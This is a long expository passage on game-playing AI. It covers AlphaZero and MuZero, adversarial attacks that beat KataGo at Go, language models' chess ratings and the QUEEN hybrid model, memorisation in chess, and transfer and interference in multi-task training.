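Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) applied the method to chess and shogi with a new program, AlphaZero, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which a captured piece changes sides and can return to the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so AlphaGo Zero's developers had turned each position into eight training examples. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero trained without the extra examples. AlphaZero also had to predict draws, which AlphaGo Zero didn't account for.

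AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi with the same network design and almost all the same settings. Its developers changed only the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the size of the training steps. It learned chess and shogi even though its convolutional network was better suited to Go. Convolutional networks are biased towards local patterns, which fits a game where neighbouring stones matter most and the rules are the same at every point. In chess, however, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row.

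| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | 8 × 8 × 119 numbers | 9 × 9 × 362 numbers | 19 × 19 × 17 numbers |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version |
| AlphaZero's result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

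Stockfish was a recent computer champion in chess, and Elmo in shogi. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 60,000, because AlphaZero's network picked out the few lines worth studying. AlphaZero ran on four neural-network chips and Stockfish on 44 ordinary processor cores, so their computing power wasn't equal. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In Go, AlphaZero played the weaker version of AlphaGo Zero, not the one that had trained for 40 days.

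AlphaZero also rediscovered the common human chess openings and beat Stockfish in matches that began from each of them, so it had learned much more than a few opening lines.

Before AlphaZero, some programs could play any game from a description of its rules, but they were fairly weak. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, and concludes that chess, shogi and Go don't differ enough to need different kinds of program. The evidence supports this only for these three board games, in which both players can see the whole position.

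### MuZero learned to look ahead without the rules

AlphaZero's search relied on the exact rules of the game for three things: finding the position that follows a move, listing the legal moves and recognising the end of a game. Few problems outside games come with such a perfect simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with a model that the program learns for itself. Their program, MuZero, has three learned parts:

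- The representation function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function gives move probabilities and a value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for each position.

The search runs entirely on hidden states. The model is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, not to reproduce the board, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect play.

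MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also played 57 Atari video games, where programs that plan ahead had done poorly. Its median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%, and it beat the best earlier method in 42 of the games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, which is true only inside its search. Some knowledge of each game moved from the search into the input. The program still receives the legal moves in the actual position and the result at the end of the game. The developers also gave the chess version the last 100 positions instead of the last 8, so that it could predict draws correctly.

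MuZero's engineered search, which relied on a learned model, helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, the learned model matched AlphaZero's perfect simulator even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds instead of the 0.1 seconds it used in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly, and gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate there. The network also played Atari well with almost no search, perhaps because training had already taught it most of what search would find.

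### What stayed narrow

Luo and colleagues class AlphaGo and AlphaZero as specialist agents because each trained program is an expert in a single game. AlphaZero's chess network started from random weights, so training on Go could not have helped it learn chess faster. No network trained on more than one game, so the experiments don't show whether practice at one would have helped with another.

A network built for one game couldn't have played another. A Go network has 362 possible outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing, so it can't represent most chess moves. People designed each network's inputs and outputs around the rules of its game, including separate inputs for castling rights in chess and captured pieces in shogi. A language model can take any game written as text as input, but that doesn't mean it can play the game well.

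The method also needs a clear score. Go, chess and shogi end in a result that a computer can determine without human judgement, and Atari games award points. A bridge has to be safe, affordable, buildable and acceptable to the people living nearby, and there is no agreed way to combine these into one score. Mathematics is closer to a game because a computer can check a proof, and DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's approach to mathematics in AlphaProof.

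Each simulation must also be quick to run. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess during nine hours of training on about 5,000 chips, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an early report on the program. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many. No engineer could build and test 44 million bridges, and simulating a bridge on a computer is slower and less exact than simulating a game of chess.

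Silver and Hassabis's (2017) blog post *AlphaGo Zero* contrasted this learning method with specialist systems that depend on large amounts of human expertise and data, which can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable. AlphaZero and MuZero greatly reduced the human work needed to build an expert program for a new game, but each game still required its own training run. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson drew opposite lessons from AlphaGo Zero about how general AI will develop.

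### Amateurish strategies that beat superhuman programs

These programs can have large gaps in their skill even within one game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

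The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo against early passing and trained an adversary again.

The new adversary found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

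The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The adversary's strategy also works against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it to beat several of them without computer help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding ring positions to KataGo's training games. The improved KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation of the same attack. More search made KataGo harder to beat, yet an adversary trained against a version from May 2024 still won 56% of games when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

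For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, which used a ring in yet another way, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. This adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for that KataGo.

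The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in case its bias towards local patterns made KataGo misjudge a ring that stretches across the board. The transformer program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks, so that bias can't be the whole cause.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely reach the positions it misjudges, because its opponent misjudges them too. This is plausible, but they reached it by elimination. The second defence also gave KataGo a different opponent in 18% of its games, and the weakness remained. If self-play is the cause, a modest number of games against one other opponent isn't enough to correct the weakness.

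A human novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation. KataGo has no language, so nobody can explain the attack to it. Its developer can only give it examples, and it learned from them too narrowly to stop variations that look almost alike to a human player.

### Skill without language

AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess without ever having had language, unlike the stroke patients who lost theirs and could still play. So great skill in a domain doesn't require language, at least where the rules are exact and a learner can practise millions of times. These programs don't show whether a learner without language could manage with only a few hundred games, as a human beginner must.

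A general learning method need not produce a general system. DeepMind used the same learning rule and network design to train separate expert-level AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go, and none of them could play the others' games. A single language model is closer to a general system because its training text includes records of chess games along with much else.

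## Language models at the chessboard

A language model that has learned chess from its training text can play against dedicated chess programs, and ratings measure the gap in playing strength between them.

### What a rating gap means

The Elo system turns a gap of *d* rating points between two players into the score that the stronger one should expect:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player is rated 400 points above another, the stronger player's expected score *E* is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91 per game. Over 100 games, that player should score about 91 points.

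This formula uses only the gap between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change nothing, so ratings from separate groups of players aren't comparable unless something links the groups. Lichess, a free chess website, rates its users on the games they play there. Another list, which rates only engines, put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, at 3444 in April 2026, according to Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, measured chess networks against a weakened Stockfish, which gives a third scale. One DeepMind network is rated 2895 on Lichess and 2505 in Badanin's test.

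### General models in Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, run a platform called Game Arena, where language models play each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from September, describes the platform's chess rules. On each turn the model receives the position as a line of text, together with all the moves so far, and must answer with one move. It gets no list of legal moves and can't use tools such as a chess engine. If the move is illegal, the platform replies only that it is invalid. After four failed attempts in one turn, the model loses the game.

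Every pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour. The scale sets the weakest model at 0:

| Model (February 2026) | Game Arena chess rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 |
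| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | – |

Google makes the two top-ranked models, but scoring by wins and losses leaves little room for favouritism. The ranking changed little when games began from 20 popular openings instead of the starting position.

The models played almost equally well in the opening, but the gap between them widened in the middle of the game. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game for illegal moves, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of them came in the first half. A common illegal move left the king in check. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that the weaker models had memorised standard openings and struggled once the position became more complicated.

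Chess strength was a poor guide to strength elsewhere. Gemini 3 Pro lost chips overall in the same report's poker tournament, which GPT-5.2 won.

Newer models play chess better. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models on Game Arena in November. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest chess rating, 1648, compared with 1437 for GPT-6 Astra and 1315 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2. By the Elo formula, Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 87% of the points against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out earlier the same year.

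Progress has been fast. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study first released in 2025, tested 13 language models. None could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

### How strong are they next to engines?

Game Arena's ratings compare language models only with each other. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), an October paper from Princeton University, tested three language models against chess engines whose strength on the Lichess scale was roughly known. Each model played four games against each of eight engines. The researchers used the same test to rate QUEEN, a model of about 4 billion weights that they had built for chess.

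| Player | Rating (Lichess-anchored) |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Median FIDE Master (a lower title) | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

QUEEN should score about 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97% against GPT-5.6 Sol. All three are far weaker than full-strength Stockfish, which examines millions of positions a second. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as strong as Stockfish limited to examining 100 positions per move.

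These ratings are rough because each model played only 32 games. Badanin puts the uncertainty at about ±70 points for 100 games, which implies more than ±120 for 32. QUEEN's lead is much larger than that, but the 130 points between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol could be luck. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted more games but found them too expensive, since one game with GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort often cost more than $15.

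Neither study tested QUEEN against Gemini 4 Carbon. If Carbon's 333-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in Game Arena held on the Lichess scale, Carbon's Lichess rating would be around 2530. This is only a guess, because a gap between two language models may not carry over to games against engines, but it suggests QUEEN's lead over the best general models has already shrunk.

### How QUEEN joins two networks

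QUEEN combines SmolLM3, a small general language model with 3 billion weights and little or no special training in chess, with a 240-million-weight network from Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network represents the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, and plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead, but it can't produce text.

Cross-attention connects them. Before every other layer in most of the language model, the researchers inserted a block that lets the text draw on Leela's internal activity:

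*h* ← *h* + tanh(*α*) · *A*(*h*, *e*)

*h* is the language model's activity at one point in the text, and *e* is Leela's activity for the 64 squares. The function *A* compares *h* with each square and returns a weighted sum of the information about the squares, with the most weight on the best matches. For example, when the model is writing about a bishop, the squares that matter to that bishop could receive the most weight. The gate *α* starts at zero, so tanh(*α*) is also zero, and the new blocks have no effect at first and come into use gradually.

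The researchers first froze both networks and trained only the connecting blocks and some new tokens for squares and pieces. The training questions had answers that a computer could check. The earliest were about what stood on a square, and later ones were about which moves were legal or what the board would look like after up to eight more moves. The model reached 96% accuracy on the hardest kind, which were about possible moves and attacks in such a future position.

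To teach it to explain a move, the researchers then trained it on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At this stage the model, called PAWN-1, had a rating of 1782. Seven rounds of further training followed, in which the language model's own weights changed as well. Each round worked like this:

1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst.
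2. The model analyses the three positions that those moves lead to. If it goes wrong in one of them, the procedure starts again from that position.
3. Another language model combines the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
4. Stockfish checks whether the main line in the new explanation is better than the one the model gave at first. If so, the explanation becomes training data, and the model learns to produce it directly.

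QUEEN's training cycle follows the same logic as AlphaGo Zero's, but its search considers only three candidate moves at a time and is written in words. The rating rose to 2697 over the seven rounds, with one drop from 2539 to 2434 that may be noise.

QUEEN's advantage is smaller when it has to calculate a whole line of play. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 92% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its full line was free of mistakes 69% of the time, compared with 67% for Gemini. It also explains chess less well than it plays. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored QUEEN's use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5 and its own at 3.61. Those scores may be biased towards the judge's own style, but it also rated Gemini above QUEEN, at 3.30.

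### What happened without the engine's network

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version of PAWN-1 without Leela. It received the same positions as written lists of pieces and squares, and trained on the same questions and GPT-5.6 Sol explanations. It was rated 514, compared with 1782 for PAWN-1, and its first move was sound in 10% of puzzles, compared with 74% for PAWN-1.

The researchers assigned a floor rating of 514 to any model that lost all 32 games. Such a model has no finite Elo rating, because no finite rating gap in the formula gives an expected score of exactly zero. The ablation therefore shows that the version without Leela was much worse, but not by how many points.

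The experiment is also weak evidence about language models in general. It tested one model with 3 billion weights, before the seven rounds that gave QUEEN most of its strength, because repeating those rounds for each variant would have required too many resources. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol play far better than 514 with no known chess network attached.

Another version kept Leela but left out the training questions. It also lost every game, and its first move was sound in only 1.3% of the puzzles. The language model therefore had to learn to interpret the expert network before it could benefit from it.

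In a test of 1,000 positions, QUEEN picked a different move from Leela in 54% of them. This is weak evidence that QUEEN does more than repeat Leela's choice and add a justification, because the researchers had selected positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, where a slightly inaccurate copy of Leela would often differ too. QUEEN is also weaker than the Leela network inside it, so some chess knowledge is lost in the conversion to words.

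### A transformer trained only on chess

Leela's network is a transformer, as language models are. DeepMind's chess transformer, published in 2024 by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, suggests that the design needs very little adjustment for chess. The model has 270 million weights and learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves. It plays by estimating how good each available move is and picking the best, without tree search. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, above the median grandmaster.

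Model size seems to matter little. In Badanin's test, a version with only 9 million weights was rated 2403, compared with 2584 for one with 136 million and 2505 for the largest. All three were rated above QUEEN, at 2354. They took 8 to 23 milliseconds per move, while QUEEN took 35 seconds because it writes out its reasoning. The training data matter much more. Badanin's own network, with 210 million weights, was trained on a billion games between people and reached only 1837.

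The network is "searchless" only when it plays. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which come from extensive search. A model can also search within the text it writes. Badanin describes MAV, a 2025 transformer trained on several board games, which reached grandmaster level in chess either with a separate search program or by writing out the search itself.

### Familiar positions and strange ones

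Skill at chess could come from remembering positions or from working out what to do in new ones. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate the two without access to the models' training data. They collected 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Less familiar positions resulted from ten random moves by each side. The least familiar had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which would hardly ever happen in a real game.

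Each model saw only the position and had to name the best move. With the least reasoning that each model allows, the share of illegal answers rose steeply:

| Kind of position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The quality of the moves fell too, but this is harder to interpret because strange positions may be more difficult to play. Pleiss and colleagues measured quality by the average loss per move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and even Leela's average ranged from 4 to 54 depending on the kind of position. Illegal moves are better evidence, since the rules are the same in every position, and Leela's program never broke them. However, 14% of Claude's answers did not contain a properly written move, so some of its errors were only in format.

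GPT-5 played much better when it reasoned more. When it went from minimal to moderate effort, its average loss fell from about 51 centipawns to 12 in familiar positions, and from about 846 to 299 in random ones, with each illegal move counted as 1,000. It used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per random one. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the relative gain per token was smallest in the random positions. That seems too strong, because GPT-5 still cut its loss there by 65%, and a model that could only recall positions would gain nothing from thinking about a board it had never seen. Unlike the Princeton study, theirs did not test any model at high effort.

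In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) raises a related doubt about smaller language models trained on chess. Tang trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million weights, on 13 million puzzle positions, each paired with its best move. KinGPT found the right first move in 70% of puzzles across 20 themes. C1-4B, a model with 4 billion weights that explains its reasoning, had scored 54% on a similar but not identical set. Because KinGPT can only answer such puzzles, Tang concludes that a high puzzle score does not prove a broader understanding of chess.

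Results from full games support this. C1-4B lost all 32 games in the Princeton test, and in 1,000 games against Badanin's weakened Stockfish it drew 12 and won none. Tang's reverse test is less convincing. A KinGPT trained on positions from complete games solved only 2% of the puzzle positions, but it was trained on about 55,000 positions instead of 13 million, so lack of data could explain the failure.

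Small changes in wording also had inconsistent effects. When Tang told two general models of similar size how many moves away checkmate was, one rose from 6% legal moves to 20%, while the other, RedPajama 3B, fell from 19% to 3%. RedPajama played legally in 95% of positions when a program rejected its illegal moves, listed the legal ones and let it try up to ten times. It found the best move in 21% of positions, up from 1%. The model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement was in the combined system of model and program.

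### Is it the training or a special part?

One way to read these results is that general training produces real skill at chess, but that using this skill takes a lot of computation. Memorised games can't explain all of the skill, because new positions usually arise after a few moves, and the best models in Game Arena built up their advantage after the opening, when remembered games no longer help. But a general model uses many thousands of tokens on each move and still plays worse than a small chess network that chooses a move in a hundredth of a second.

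The other interpretation is that the highest level of skill requires a component dedicated to chess. QUEEN is the best evidence for this among language models, because a small model reached nearly grandmaster strength once it could draw on Leela. Much of the lead that full-strength engines hold also comes from search procedures that people wrote.

The searchless transformer makes the second reading less persuasive. It uses an ordinary network design and no search, yet it plays better than QUEEN. Like Leela's network, it was trained intensively on chess. The results so far therefore show that very strong play depends on a lot of good chess data, but they don't settle whether a separate network has to be trained on that data or a general model could learn from it in its own weights.

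Studies of further training have so far used small models. Dionisopoulos and colleagues took a general model with 7 billion weights, trained it on 120 million tokens that were mostly chess, and then applied reinforcement learning. It did better than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, on several chess tests. It learned more from short answers that gave only the best move or the best line than from long explanations. But when it was trained on single best moves, its written reasoning after reinforcement learning often didn't fit the move it chose.

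*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), a post on Google's blog, cites Gemini 3's references to pawn structure and king safety in its "thoughts" as evidence of strategic reasoning that resembles human play. Such remarks may describe how the model found its move, or they may just repeat what people often write about chess, so there is reason for caution about what models write as they play.

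A more decisive experiment would compare two copies of a large general model. Researchers would train one extensively to play chess itself and use the same computing power to teach the other to read Leela's network. Both would then play the same engines and be tested on boards with randomly placed pieces. If the first copy matched the second and stopped making illegal moves on the random boards, a separate chess network would be unnecessary. If it levelled off hundreds of rating points lower, the case for a separate network would be much stronger. The researchers would also have to check whether the chess training had made the model worse at anything else.

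## One network trained on many tasks: does one skill help another?

Extra chess training could make a general model better at other tasks, make it worse at them, or have no effect on them. Transfer is the effect of training on one task on performance at another, and interference is harmful transfer. To find out whether the skills in one network help each other, researchers have to compare it with networks trained on fewer tasks.

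### How Gato combined 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, has one set of weights for text, pictures, games and robots. Reed and colleagues converted all its data into tokens as follows:

| Data | How it became tokens |
|---|---|
| Text | Each word or piece of a word got one of 32,000 numbers |
| Images | Squares of 16 × 16 pixels, one token for each square |
| Button presses | Whole numbers below 1,024 |
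| Joint positions and forces | Values squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, rounded to one of 1,024 steps and numbered from 32,000 upwards |

When Gato played a game or controlled a robot, the tokens for what it observed came first, then a separator, then the tokens for its action. Some tasks share controls and kinds of observation, so the researchers began each control test with part of a successful demonstration to identify the task for the network.

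Gato learned the simulated control tasks by imitating specialist agents, so the experiment tested whether one network could hold many skills that other networks had learned separately.

Gato learned many tasks with one network, but it did worse at Atari than a network of the same size and design trained only on Atari. Gato reached the average human score in 23 games. The Atari-only network reached it in 44 of 51, and in the other seven the recorded experts were also below the human average. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would catch up. They had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time, and in their tests with three sizes of network, the larger ones did better. If they are right, Gato did worse because its many tasks had to share a network with limited capacity.

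The researchers also tested whether old skills helped with new ones. They left four tasks out of the training data, trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the rest, and then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of one of the four. Training on all the remaining data helped most with balancing a pole on a cart and with assembling parts using a simulated robot arm. Training on text and images alone made no difference to the pole task and hurt performance on the assembly task, but it helped with collecting apples in a three-dimensional world, perhaps because that world looks somewhat like a photograph. In the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights did best, so the earlier training didn't help and may have hurt.

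Gato's earlier training helped most clearly when a new task closely resembled an old one. In all of Gato's original robot data, the arm stacked a red block on a blue one. The researchers then recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green. After training on them, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200. The researchers also added simulated examples of the new task to Gato's training, which may explain part of the gap. Gato is better evidence that one network can hold many skills than that those skills help each other, because the benefit mostly came from similar tasks.

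### DreamerV3 shares its settings, not its weights

DreamerV3, the algorithm that found diamonds in Minecraft, trains new networks for every task, so one task can't interfere with another or help it. Engineers can still reuse the algorithm in a new domain without adjusting it.

The main obstacle to this was that different tasks produce numbers of very different sizes. Hafner and colleagues dealt with it partly by compressing large values:

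symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) · ln(|*x*| + 1)

An input of 1 becomes 0.69 and an input of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so the same settings can work for both. The algorithm predicts rewards on a similarly compressed scale.

Unlike Gato, DreamerV3 learns by trial and error and needs no expert to imitate. Its success depended more on learning to predict what it would observe than on learning to predict rewards. This matters for sharing skills between tasks, because a system can learn from observations even where nobody has defined a reward. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn about the world from internet videos.

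### How one task's gradient affects another

When tasks do share weights, gradient descent can make them help or harm each other. A task's gradient is the list of slopes of its loss, one for each weight. Suppose that task 1 has the gradient *g*₁ and task 2 has the gradient *g*₂. A training step of size *η* that lowers task 1's loss changes the weights by −*η* *g*₁. If the step is small, task 2's loss changes by about

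Δ*L*₂ ≈ −*η* *g*₁ · *g*₂

The dot stands for multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. For example, if a network has two weights, with *g*₁ = (1, 2), *g*₂ = (2, −2) and *η* = 0.1, then *g*₁ · *g*₂ = 1 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = −2, and task 2's loss rises by about 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Task 1's loss falls by about 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. Lowering the first weight helps both tasks, but lowering the second helps task 1 and hurts task 2.

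If *g*₁ · *g*₂ is positive, a step for one task also helps the other. If it is zero, the step neither helps nor harms the other task, at least at first. The product is zero when the two tasks depend on entirely different weights, which is why Han and colleagues think separate neurons for grammar and arithmetic could prevent interference.

When the network trains on both tasks at once, the combined gradient in the example is (3, 0), so the second weight doesn't change. Both tasks improve despite the conflict, with task 1's loss falling by about 0.3 and task 2's by about 0.6. Each loss would have fallen more, by 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, after a step on that task alone.

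A task with a much larger gradient can still overwhelm the other. If *g*₂ were three times as large, (6, −6), the combined step would raise task 1's loss by about 0.1.

These calculations hold only for one small update to the weights. Gradients change as the weights change, so two tasks can conflict early in training and help each other later. Researchers must therefore also measure how well the finished network performs.

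### One agent against 26 single-game agents

Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, observed what looks like severe interference. They trained one network on eight Atari games using UniZero, which, like MuZero, plans with a learned model. The network soon mastered Pong, a simple game. In Seaquest, a harder game, its performance improved for a while and then collapsed, while many of its neurons stopped responding to any input. Pu and colleagues think the gradients from the easy games overwhelmed those from the hard ones.

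Pu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce conflicts between the gradients from different games. Telling the network which game it was playing made little lasting difference. Adjusting the gradients made each training step about 40% slower and helped only in some games. A mixture-of-experts design worked best. When the router sends two games to different experts, the games' gradients in the expert layer affect different weights and can't conflict. They also derived an upper limit on the conflict, and this limit falls as the games share fewer experts.

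Their final system, ScaleZero, learned 26 Atari games with one agent. They compared it with 26 separate UniZero agents, each trained on one game, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1:

| System | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 26 single-game UniZero agents | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One UniZero agent for all games | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One ScaleZero agent for all games | 0.39 | 0.16 |

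Pu and colleagues interpret the higher mean as a sign that the games helped each other, but the evidence is weak. The mean is only 0.01 higher, and the median is lower, so the shared agent was probably no better in a typical game. ScaleZero also has a better design than UniZero, so the fair comparison would be with 26 single-game ScaleZero agents. Results were also close on 18 simulated robot tasks, where the mean was 770 for the shared agent and 787 for the separate ones.

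ScaleZero is good evidence that a suitable design can prevent most of the performance loss that comes from sharing one network across tasks. The design includes some parts built for particular tasks, such as a separate input network for each robot task, but the engineers let the router divide the experts among the games.

### Training on one kind of puzzle, testing on another

A more direct test of transfer is to train a model on one subject and see what happens to its scores on others. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, did this with six categories of visual puzzle. "Cognition" covers tasks such as rotating a shape mentally, "algorithmic" covers tasks such as tracing a path through a grid step by step, and "graphs" covers networks of points and lines. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on one category at a time, then tested it on types of puzzle that they had kept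 out of training. The table gives the change in score, out of 100:

| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
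| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Twenty-five of the 30 scores outside the training category rose. Cognition training helped in every category, while geometry training lowered scores in three. Meng and colleagues suspect that geometry problems taught the model to read answers directly from the picture, which fails when a puzzle requires working through steps. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

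Some of the gains may have little to do with the subject of the training. Logic scores rose by 5.8 to 9.9 points whatever the model had trained on, and they rose most after training on the "puzzles" category. The model may have become better at something all the tasks require, such as reading the picture carefully or giving its answer in the right format.

Practice at one game improved the model's score at another in 11 of 12 cases, but the gains were uneven. Practice at Minesweeper raised its score from 0.3 to 45.3 at FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Practice at FrozenLake raised its Minesweeper score only from 1.1 to 7.6 and made it slightly worse at 2048, a game of sliding and merging tiles. Practicing the game itself worked far better, raising the FrozenLake score to 97.7 and the Minesweeper score to 42.4.

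Conversation games show a similar pattern. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15 player roles from nine games, such as Taboo, where one player describes a word without using forbidden words. Practice at games about maps and grids helped models play purely verbal ones. Sometimes practice at a different game worked better than practice at the target game, but models played only about 20 games in each test, so a few of these cases may be luck.

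Momentè and colleagues also compared how training changed the models' weights. Models trained on the same game changed in similar ways, but this similarity hardly predicted which skills would transfer. For now, the only reliable way to tell which skills transfer is to test the models on the games.

### The order of training matters

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, studied mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. They took a language model with 4 billion weights that had been through pretraining only, and used reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from each subject. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Training on a single subject changed the scores by these numbers of percentage points:

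| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and that practice of any kind brought this knowledge out. If so, reinforcement learning on logic made the model's existing knowledge easier to use rather than teaching it mathematics.

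The science scores need even more caution. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model began at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. It reached only 20% after training on mathematics and 22% after training on logic. A model could make gains of that size by learning to answer in the required form, without learning any science.

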